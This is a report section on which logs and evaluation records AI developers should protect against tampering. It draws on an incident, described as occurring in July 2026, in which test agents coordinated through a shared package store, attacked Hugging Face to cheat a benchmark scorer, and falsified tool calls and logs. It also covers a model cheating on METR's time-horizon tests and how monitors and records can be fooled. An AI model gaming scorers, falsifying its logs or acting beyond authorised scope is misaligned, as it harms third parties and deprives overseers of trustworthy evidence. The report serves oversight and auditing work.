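A record is independent of another if a different system writes it and nobody who can alter one can alter the other. Agent records usually have no independent counterpart. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them the harness, the software that drives the agent, is the only writer of the record. They then made one harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness used a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because it can reveal only changes made after the harness wrote the record.

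Careful reading is a poor substitute for a protected log. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and a human panel flagged 37%. Another AI reader flagged 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched records. In a separate set of runs, the researchers compared the records with a ledger kept outside the harness. This comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left tool calls out of its records on 19 of 28 runs, although it was unmodified and no attacker was involved.

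For the invoice agent, the file server's access log can serve the same purpose as the ledger, provided the agent's account cannot write to it. It would show that the agent's account opened the payroll file at 09:14, regardless of what the agent's own log contains.

Supporting records can change what other records mean, even if nobody edits the other records. Suppose a manager approves the payroll read at 09:20, six minutes after it happened. If somebody has set the approval server's clock back ten minutes, the server will stamp the approval 09:10, and the read will appear to have been approved in advance. Every entry is exactly as the server wrote it, so only a record of clock changes reveals the problem.

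Model versions matter for a similar reason, because a test result is of little use if nobody knows which build produced it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists traceability to the system version, recency and authenticity among the qualities that operational evidence needs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a question for companies about whether the timestamp, model version and pipeline stage are enough to reconstruct each event in full. Logging settings show whether a gap in the log means that nothing happened or that recording was off. Keys are used to check who signed an entry, so someone who can swap them can make a forged entry pass.

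This step could be repeated forever, because the log of clock changes has a timestamp too. In practice, a company can stop when it reaches a record that an outsider holds or can check, such as the time published by a public time service.

### Starting from hazards or from attackers

The European drafts select events by risk, so a company that follows them will probably start from a list of hazards. CEN's *AI Risk Management*, a May 2026 draft that accompanies its logging draft, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and includes an annex of examples. A hiring agent, for example, might rank applicants lower because of their nationality. The company would then protect the applications, the rankings and any records that show how the agent got from one to the other.

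This approach is good at finding slow or scattered harms that have not yet required a decision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a related method, which starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the information needed to test each one. The method picks out records that a list of decisions could easily omit, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Without a record of that change, an investigator might have blamed the training data.

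A hazard list is less useful for identifying records about the safety evidence itself. An edited test score doesn't directly hurt anyone, so the score is unlikely to appear on the list, even though it may be the reason a dangerous model gets released. The list also depends on its author's definition of harm. The CEN draft counts damage to property only where it can lead to injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, so a coding agent that deletes a customer's software might not create a hazard under the draft.

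The other common starting point is to list possible attackers, such as an outside intruder, an employee, the company and the agent, and consider what each could reach and would want to change. Pirch and colleagues, who approach agents as an operating-system security problem, recommend logging permission checks, credential access and the installation of new skills. A company working back from a release decision might not think to log any of these.

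But an attacker list includes only the attackers its author thinks of. A few years ago, few companies would have listed their own agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The list also sets no clear limit on which records to protect, because an administrator can reach nearly everything, and it misses records that are lost by accident.

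The advantage of working back from decisions is that it gives the company a reason to leave a record out. The other two lists are still useful as checks. The company can use the list of hazards to find decisions it forgot, and the list of attackers to help judge how likely somebody is to try to change a given record.

### Ranking the records

The six steps usually produce more records than a company can afford to protect equally well. A simple formula puts them in order:

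expected yearly loss = chance of an attempt × chance it goes unnoticed × chance it changes the decision × loss if it does

Each chance assumes that the previous event has happened. For example, the chance that a change goes unnoticed assumes that somebody has tried to make one.

For a tool-call log, suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone tries to alter it, a 50% chance that nobody notices, a 40% chance that the altered log changes a decision, and a loss of $50 million if it does. The expected yearly loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $50 million = $200,000. Hardware temperature readings might have the same figures, except that a false reading would almost never change a safety decision. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the expected yearly loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001 × $50 million = $500.

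All of these inputs are invented, and a real company would also be guessing at most of them. The formula can help rank records, but it does not measure what tampering will cost. If each of the four inputs for the tool-call log were three times too high, the result would be 81 times too high, but the corrected figure of about $2,500 would still be above the $500 for the temperature readings. The ranking is much less reliable when results are close. For example, a log of changes to settings might come out at 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.3 × $50 million = $120,000, which is below the tool-call log. If the chance of an attempt were 2% instead of 1%, the settings log would come out at $240,000 and rank above the tool-call log.

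The order also depends on which other records exist. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the outside ledger missed 2 of 66 alterations, or about 3%. If a similar ledger cut a company's chance of missing an alteration from 0.5 to 0.03, the figure for its tool-call log would drop from $200,000 to $12,000, well below the figure for its log of settings changes.

The formula counts a change as harmless if somebody notices it, but that is true only if the company can restore the original. If an agent wipes the only copy of the tool-call log, everyone will notice, but they will still have to decide without the log. For a record with no second copy, it is safer to enter the chance that nobody can repair the damage in time, instead of the chance that nobody notices it. If that chance is 1, the figure for the tool-call log doubles to $400,000.

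### Ten records from a coding agent

A hypothetical company sells a coding agent that edits customers' software and runs commands on their machines. The agent gives 10 million responses a day, each 1,000 tokens long. That makes 10 billion tokens a day, or about 40 gigabytes of text at four bytes a token.

The company lists four safety decisions: whether to release a new version, whether to let the agent run commands without approval, whether to pause it after an alert, and whether to report an incident. These decisions depend on claims such as "this build passed the cyberattack tests with the settings that customers will get" and "no run last month touched files outside the customer's project". The company derives eight records from the claims. An engineer suggests adding activations and hardware temperatures because both are available.

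The table ranks all ten using invented inputs and a loss of $50 million in each case. The company chooses to fully protect records above $100,000, protect only summaries of those between $10,000 and $100,000, and leave out the rest.

| Record | Attempt | Unnoticed | Changes decision | Expected yearly loss | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release tests: transcripts, scores, settings | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.5 | $300,000 | Protect fully |
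| Monitor alerts and reviewers' decisions | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $300,000 | Protect fully |
| Tool calls with arguments and results | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $200,000 | Protect fully |
| Approvals of risky commands | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $150,000 | Protect fully |
| Changes to versions, thresholds and logging settings | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.3 | $120,000 | Protect fully |
| Clock and signing-key records | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.2 | $40,000 | Protect fully |
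| Prompts and replies | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.06 | $30,000 | Protect in summary |
| Monitor scores | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.05 | $25,000 | Protect in summary |
| Activations | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.05 | $2,250 | Leave out |
| Hardware temperatures | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.001 | $500 | Leave out |

The clock and key records are an exception to the company's rule. The rule would give them only summary protection at $40,000, but the five records above them are hard to trust without them. They are also tiny, so full protection costs little.

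Protecting a record in summary means leaving the full data in ordinary storage and protecting something smaller that would reveal a change to the data. For prompts and replies, this could be a 32-byte fingerprint of each response. The fingerprints total 320 megabytes a day, less than 1% of the size of the text. Because the fingerprints can't restore the text, the company copies the full text of a run into protected storage if an alert goes off.

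The summary of the monitor scores needs more care because an hourly average would hide a single score of 0.91. The company could protect the highest score in each hour, the number of scores above several levels, and a fingerprint of the whole series. The counts would help someone judge later whether the threshold should have been 0.80 or 0.95.

The company leaves out activations from routine use because none of its four decisions depends on them, and they would take up many thousands of times as much space as the text. If researchers rely on activation patterns to interpret the model's behaviour in a release test, those activations are part of the test evidence and belong in the top row.

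This list suits an agent that starts each job afresh. If the agent keeps notes between jobs, a false note planted in March could steer a run in June. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which proposes what to document after an agent incident, recommends keeping tamper-resistant records of changes to an agent's memory. It also recommends documenting the agent's degree of autonomy, both as designed and in practice. The company's list covers autonomy only in part, through the records of approvals and settings changes.

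### When the auditor stops taking the developer's word

The table assumes that the company itself makes the decisions and wants to get them right. An outside auditor may assume less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer provides. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust and needs more records.

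An AAL-1 audit usually lasts a few weeks. The auditors test one system through its API, read some internal information and mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. They produce most of the important evidence themselves, so the coding company would mainly need a reliable record of which version they tested.

An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditors see samples of training and test logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and information about past incidents. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that customers get the audited model. They also read release checklists and logs of who escalated which concern. The coding company's list would need to include these governance records, and its version records would themselves become evidence.

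An audit at this level can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the company is not deceiving the auditors. Even an honest company can unknowingly hand over a log from which an employee or an agent has deleted the bad transcripts. The sampled logs therefore already need protection at AAL-2, although Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure only at AAL-4.

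At AAL-3, auditors stay for years and can examine any system, process or decision. They need internal messages about safety and a full account of computing use, backed by cryptographic proof, so they can detect large training runs that the company has not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors find the flagship product well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. For the coding company, the records to protect would therefore also cover internal versions that customers never see, including any that its own engineers use with fewer restrictions.

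AAL-4 assumes that a well-funded company will exploit any chance to cheat. The auditors inspect hardware, make unannounced visits and look for even fairly small hidden training runs. Temperature readings could matter at this level, although the proposal does not name them, because hot chips in a machine that the company calls idle would be evidence of undeclared work. If governments were relying on the audit to check an agreement, the chance that a false reading changes a decision might be 0.3 and the loss $1 billion. The formula then gives 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $1 billion = $3 million, which moves temperature readings from the bottom of the table to the top.

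Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. A rule that names record types is incomplete unless it also says how far the auditor trusts the company, because the value of a temperature log, for example, can range from worthless to decisive depending on the level.

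### How the procedure fails

The procedure can find only the records behind decisions that somebody thought to list. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. The store's contents, more than 70,000 messages and files, became one of METR's main sources. A company working back from its safety decisions that spring would probably have treated the store as routine infrastructure rather than as a record to protect.

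Incidents also raise questions that nobody asked at release. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to obtain complete transcripts, run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The coding company's list covers only part of the transcripts and none of the other items.

The daily fingerprint from section 1 helps here if it covers everything the company stores. The company can also write down in advance what would reopen a decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The company can then identify which record it would need to detect each such behaviour.

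Judging records one at a time can also lead to mistakes. Suppose the coding company has a tool-call log and a separate ledger of the same calls. Each would expose tampering with the other, so the company estimates a 3% chance that tampering with either one would go unnoticed, which gives an expected loss of $12,000 for each. Both fall below the threshold for full protection, so the company reduces protection for both. Someone who can alter both records then has a 50% chance of going unnoticed, and the expected loss is back at $200,000. Each estimate was reasonable, but it depended on the company protecting the other record.

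Change records can also seem unimportant individually but matter together. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination. If an engineer had considered each change separately, they might have said that losing its record wouldn't matter. The company should therefore also consider the loss of all the records behind a claim at once, and fully protect at least one record in any set whose combined loss would matter.

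The hardest failure to fix is that the company usually applies the procedure to itself. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that without a policy on which evidence to capture, the selection becomes arbitrary and "the historian becomes too powerful". The ranking formula can make a biased selection look rigorous. Suppose the company enters a probability of 0.01 that someone tries to tamper with its tool-call log, 0.2 that the tampering goes unnoticed and 0.1 that it changes a decision. The expected loss then falls from $200,000 to $10,000, and an outsider would struggle to show that any of those probabilities was wrong.

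Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who saw record-keeping change their organisation called the change positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records or falsified them. People who manipulate the records they have to keep may also manipulate the list of which records to keep.

Outside approval of the list of records would help, provided the outsider sees the decisions, claims and estimates behind it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did not have the documents that would show how the company had identified hazards and derived its safety requirements, so while they could judge the argument, they could not tell what it might have left out. METR had more success after the Hugging Face incident, when it told OpenAI that the transcripts it had were incomplete and received a more comprehensive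 set. Some of the activity was still missing, though, and OpenAI had chosen the dates covered.

METR takes no payment for such assessments, but many evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that a California legislator, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, has called this a possible conflict of interest. California passed a law on standards for independent verification organisations in September 2026, and an expert group is due to recommend in November whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Until such standards exist, a rule-writer can limit the company's discretion by listing a few records in the rule itself and requiring a written reason for each one the company leaves out. The company should have to give those reasons before an incident, when it doesn't yet know which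 records could reflect badly on it.

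## Agent traces and deployment telemetry

A company can test its reasons for leaving records out by looking at which records investigators needed after a real incident. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case because OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both published reports on it the following month. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw to obtain a secret string called the flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through the shared package store mentioned in section 3, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, looking for something that would help them pass.

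### What the investigators could reconstruct

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote a joint report. METR worked mainly from a copy of the message store and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The messages were hard to understand on their own, so the investigators matched them to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. This showed which agents had assigned tasks to which others, and what those tasks were. One agent, for example, had sent hundreds of assignments.

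OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. METR took a random sample of messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided almost 1,200 transcripts, selected because they mentioned the location of the message store. With these, METR traced 93 of 100 newly sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a likely author. The investigators learned only at this stage that agents had falsified some tool calls.

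The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in a tool result. When METR tested the method on 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose method spread to the others did, but METR notes that its timestamps, and therefore this order, may be wrong.

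Resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped parts of many transcripts, and other transcripts ended early. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why, and they can't tell whether those agents would have succeeded in cheating on their tasks.

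The period before the attack is even less clear. After agents gained administrator access to the package store, OpenAI replaced it on 6 July with a new one that did not contain the old messages. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old system's storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

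METR also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message store. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, when agents already had administrator permissions on the computers that ran the store. METR thinks significant edits are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them. Daily copies kept out of the agents' reach would have provided much better evidence than this argument about motive.

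The two reports appear to conflict on whether the transcripts were accurate. METR found at least 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls, which showed a false command or a false result. The falsifications it found were small, obvious tests, though it could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if the graders and monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received. A company that claims its logs are intact should therefore specify which logs it means.

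### One tool call, field by field

The problems with times and missing activity show why "log all tool calls" is too loose a requirement. Each call needs enough fields for someone to work out later what happened and who allowed it. For the invoice agent's payroll read, a full entry might contain the following:

| Field | Entry for run 118, step 14 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent invoice-7, using its own credential | Which agent acted? |
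| Authoriser | Accounts clerk who started the run; no separate approval | Whose authority did it use? |
| Time | Requested 09:14:20, returned 09:14:21, by the file server's clock | What came first? |
| Arguments | `read_file`, `payroll/september.csv` | What did it try to do? |
| Result | Success, 212 rows, fingerprint of the rows | Did it work, and what did it get? |
| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 12, version 3 of the rules | Should the system have stopped it? |
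| Versions | Model, agent software and file tool | What would someone need to rerun or repair? |

The identity field works only if each agent has its own credential. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one for the package store. An access log can record that a shared credential was used, but not which agent used it. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads after the compromise in early July.

The result of an action can change the meaning of the rest of its log entry. OpenAI's timeline includes three attempts on 6 July to reach outside web addresses through the new package store, all of which returned an error. The first successful connection came shortly after midnight on 8 July. If the log had recorded only the agent, the time and the address, an investigator could have dated the agents' return to the internet about a day and a half too early.

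Published field lists overlap with this one but serve other purposes. *Authorization Architectures* describes a tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of the permission, the time and session, and the provenance. Provenance, meaning where the content that prompted the call came from, is a valuable addition. If an invoice contained hidden text telling the agent to open the payroll file, the seven fields in this report's list would show an ordinary read started by a clerk. However, the paper's list leaves out the call's result because it describes the call at the moment when a system decides whether to allow it.

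OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry formats, has conventions for generative AI. As of late 2025, they defined standard names for the agent, the model, the tool and the call's identifier. The call's arguments and results were optional because they can be large or sensitive, and the conventions had no standard field for human approvals or policy decisions. A company could therefore follow them without recording what the agent read or who allowed it. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends logging a deployed model's inputs and outputs and an agent's tool use, but doesn't specify the fields. Rule-writers can use OpenTelemetry's names to make logs comparable across products, but should also require logs to include arguments, results, human approvals and policy decisions.

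### The other records

Tool-call logs show what an agent did, but other records are needed to show what it was asked to do, who was watching it and whether the log is complete.

| Record | Safety question | Fields that carry the answer | Misleading change | What a company can usually leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | What did people ask for, and what did they get? | System prompt, user's request, attachments, reply, time | Removing the instruction that explains an action | Repeated copies of earlier conversation |
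| Tool calls and results | What did the agent do? | The seven fields above | Replacing a file name, or an error with a success | Bulky returned data, if a fingerprint and a retrievable copy exist |
| Written reasoning | What did the model write before acting? | Raw text and its place in the run | Cutting a passage in which the model notes that an act is forbidden | Summaries made for display |
| Permissions and approvals | Who allowed the act, and when? | Approver, exact action, scope, expiry, time | Moving an approval to before the act | Clicks that grant nothing |
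| Monitor and classifier scores | Did anyone have a chance to intervene? | Score, threshold then in force, monitor version, alert, reviewer's decision | Raising the recorded threshold so that a missed alert looks correct | Most low scores, if a protected summary exists |
| Access to model weights | Who could have copied or run the model? | Account, model version, operation, amount of data, destination | Labelling a copy as a routine load | Separate entries for each block that an approved server reads |
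| Network traffic | What did the system reach? | Agent run, destination, time, volume, response | Removing a destination | Contents that the tool log already holds |
| Changes to logging | Does a gap mean that nothing happened? | Who made the change, old and new values, time | Deleting the entry that shows recording was off | Changes to how a screen displays the log |

The approver field should state whether a person or an agent gave the approval, and where the approver's authority came from, especially when agents work together. In the Hugging Face incident, agents used words such as "GO" and "VETO" to approve or block each other's plans. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and one of these readers suggested that a malicious change to Hugging Face's code might be less worrying because the agent behind it had obtained approval from "the board", meaning the other agents.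 An entry that said only "approved: yes" could lead a reviewer to make the same mistake.

A monitor's score is little use without the threshold that applied at the time, as the raised threshold in section 1 showed. The monitor's version matters too. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. To check this, an outsider would have to run that version of the monitor, at its actual threshold, on the original transcripts. A newer version tuned after the incident might catch the agents only because its designers already knew what to look for.

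The reviewer's decision belongs in the same record as the alert. The staff who investigated the June alert described in section 3 knew that agents were using the package store as a message board. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not see the significance of this. A useful entry would state what the reviewers saw, what they decided, why, and whom they told. According to The Decoder, METR also wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in more depth.

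Records of access to weights can be complete only if the list of weights is complete. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had seen little use. An accurate log covering only the known versions would have missed any use of that one. The company therefore needs to protect the inventory of saved versions along with the access log.

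One advantage of network records is that another party often has a matching set. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had left on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. These matches helped the companies establish that they were investigating the same attack. If somebody at OpenAI had altered its logs, Hugging Face's records would still have linked the attack to OpenAI.

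Changes to the software that writes the log count as changes to the logging system, and they can be a serious weakness in agents that people run on their own computers. Pirch and colleagues describe how users extend such agents with "skills", which are sets of instructions that can include programs. Online marketplaces offered more than a million skills at the time of the study, and a security service had documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. An agent can install a skill or even modify its own code. If it keeps its log as a plain file that its own account can write to, a program bundled with a skill could probably overwrite the file. This follows from the lack of separation that section 1 described in the four agents Pirch and colleagues tested, so installing a skill should count as a change to the logging system unless something outside the agent writes the log.

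The July incident shows that a separate writer can protect a log from edits but not from false input. Agents often edited or deleted logs inside their own test environments, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because a different mechanism recorded those. The agents also falsified tool calls by interfering with the system that carried them out, so the transcript recorded false information as it arrived. A company can protect against this by also logging the call on the tool's side, as the file server does for the invoice agent.

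### What written reasoning can prove

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. In the July incident, this text was among the most informative evidence, and without it investigators would have struggled to tell whether the agents understood what they were doing. METR found that many of the agents had written that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the "target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". An agent that had mistaken the attack for part of the test would be unlikely to write this.

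The agents' motives are harder to establish. Fortune reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also described them as trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR concluded that most were more interested in learning how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour, 97 had written about getting at the scorer or information about it, and 89 about finding a solution or other agents' attempts. An AI classifier that picked one main motive for each agent labeled about 60% as seeking the scorer and 30% as seeking solutions or earlier attempts. METR did not check these labels in detail and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate.

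Even a transcript protected from tampering proves only that the model wrote certain words at a certain point in the run, not that those words caused its action. The model might have done the same thing after writing a different justification, or none. It might also have left out a consideration that affected its choice. People can be mistaken about their own motives too, but an investigator can at least question them and compare their answers with what is known about the rest of their lives.

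When a trace doesn't mention an aim, that is especially weak evidence that the agent lacked it. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. The agents may have had no such aim, or they may have had it and not written it down. METR took the finding as limited evidence, partly because the AI agents that searched the transcripts might have missed examples or misreported them. Those search agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

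Investigators can learn more about causes by changing one thing and running the model again. The agents wrote that they falsified tool calls because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI was not using a scorer that did this. If investigators had told new copies of the agents so and the falsification had stopped, they would have had much stronger evidence that the belief caused it. METR could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Such a test requires a company to keep the model version, prompts and settings as well as the reasoning.

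A rule should therefore call this record "the reasoning text that the model produced", not "the reasons for the model's action". It should also protect the raw text. OpenAI let METR quote only 30 extracts of reasoning verbatim in METR's public report, so readers have to rely on paraphrases for much of the rest. In some of these paraphrases, METR marks phrases whose meaning it was unsure of. If a company stored only summaries, its own investigators would also have to work without the original wording.

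### When a sample is enough

Full traces take up a lot of space, and many companies will want to keep only some of them. A small random sample works well for questions about trends. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day and keeps traces from 1% of them, or 10,000. If 4% of all sessions contain a failed tool call, the estimate from the sample will usually fall between 3.6% and 4.4%. That is precise enough to show a rise to 5% the next day.

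The same sample usually misses rare events. Suppose that in 20 of the million sessions an agent tries to use a stolen password. Each of those sessions has a 99% chance of being left out, so the company has only about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of catching even one. To raise that to 95%, it would have to keep about 14% of all sessions. Even if it caught one, it would learn very little about the other 19.

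To save time, METR ran some of the early searches in its investigation on only 10 to 30 transcripts. A later search of all 1,300 or so found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human. A random sample of 30 would have had only a 7% to 13% chance of including any of them. Falsified tool calls were much more common, and a sample of 30 would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one affected transcript. But an early search for deception did not pick up the falsified calls, so investigators can miss behavior even when they have the transcripts that record it.

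Sampling does even more damage when agents work together. A 1% sample of the 1,200 agents on the message board would have held about 12 transcripts. It would almost certainly have included some of the roughly 700 attackers, but the chance of it containing the transcripts of both a given message's writer and a particular reader would have been only 1 in 10,000. METR worked out who was coordinating whom by matching messages to their writers and readers, which it could not have done with such a sample. Sampling may also miss the start of an incident. A few hours after the first message, about 50 agents had joined the board, and a 1% sample would have had a 60% chance of containing none of them. According to the summary on Redwood's website, METR and Redwood found that the agents had already developed a universal cheat for the benchmark by then.

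To reduce storage, a company could sample only the long text and keep the seven tool-call fields, approvals, alerts and changes to settings for every run. It could also hold all the text for a while, then keep the runs that raised an alert and a random selection of the rest. The random selection is important because alerts find only what somebody thought to look for, much as OpenAI's first search for signs of the intrusion found a minority of the activity. The company should sample whole runs, since sampling individual steps would break up the sequence that explains them.

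Developers have to keep the full text for longer than it takes to discover a problem. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. If OpenAI had deleted ordinary transcripts after a week, many from the first day would have been gone by then. The sampling rate and the deletion date are logging settings, so lowering the rate or moving the date earlier should leave an entry in the protected record of changes.

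## Evaluation outputs and model activations

A test result depends on every run behind it, whereas a sample of traces can show how a deployed agent usually behaves. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. The same set of runs gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

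### One set of runs, three results

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure. METR gives a model six separate attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in total. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

A run counts as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

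Suppose a task takes an expert 16 hours and a model attempts it six times, with two honest successes, one honest failure and three cheats. The success rate is 33% if the cheats count as failures, 67% if METR excludes them and 83% if they count as successes. If the model cheated in all six runs, excluding them would leave no data for that task.

METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3-hour figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but this removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so the interval is 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

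All three figures come from the same genuine transcripts. A developer that wanted its model to look safe could quote the first figure, and one that wanted to impress customers could quote the last, without altering any record. To check the choice, a reader would need:

- the rule on cheating and the date METR adopted it, to rule out a choice made after seeing the results;
- the task instructions, to see whether they really forbade what the model did;
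- the transcripts of the runs that METR flagged, plus a sample of those it didn't, because an unnoticed cheat still counts as a success;
- the reviewers' judgement on each flagged run, including any they later changed;
- the result of every run and the code that turns the results into a time horizon.

The third item matters because METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers then examine only the flagged runs. The last item matters because the calculation can be wrong even if the runs are sound. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and in March 2026 it corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its measurements.

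These records would still not be enough to check METR's main safety conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the time horizon was so uncertain, METR also relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's records of those benchmarks are therefore safety-relevant too under the procedure in section 3. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR states that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and a protected copy of the pre-review draft would let an outsider confirm this.

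### What an evaluation record contains

Even without cheating, a score means little if nobody knows how the tester obtained it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta language model. One source reported that it scored 63.7 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and another reported 48.8. The scores differed because the sources used different evaluation harnesses, the programs that put the questions to the model and mark its answers.

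A useful evaluation record therefore has at least these parts:

| Part of the record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Test version | A reader compares scores from two different sets of questions |
| Model checkpoint (the exact saved version) and active safeguards | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Prompts, word for word | Nobody can tell whether the wording caused the result |
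| Tools and harness | A model fails because it had no tool for the job |
| Token budget, time limit and retries | A model that ran out of tokens looks incapable |
| Every run, including failed and discarded ones | One lucky run passes for typical performance |
| Full transcripts | A reader can't distinguish a solution from a cheat |
| Grader's code or instructions, and its judgements | A faulty grader goes unnoticed |
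| Exclusion rules, with dates | Somebody writes the rule after seeing which runs it would remove |

Different versions of a test can share a name. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, that OpenAI changed the published biology benchmark ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions when it tested its o3 model. OpenAI wanted a harder, more realistic test, and it disclosed the change. A reader who saw only the benchmark's name and a low score could have concluded that o3 was worse at biology than it was.

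The model's name doesn't reliably identify the checkpoint either, since a provider can update a model without renaming it. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) recommends recording the exact version and, for a model accessed over the internet, the date of access. A developer that has the weights can record a fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if someone swapped in another checkpoint.

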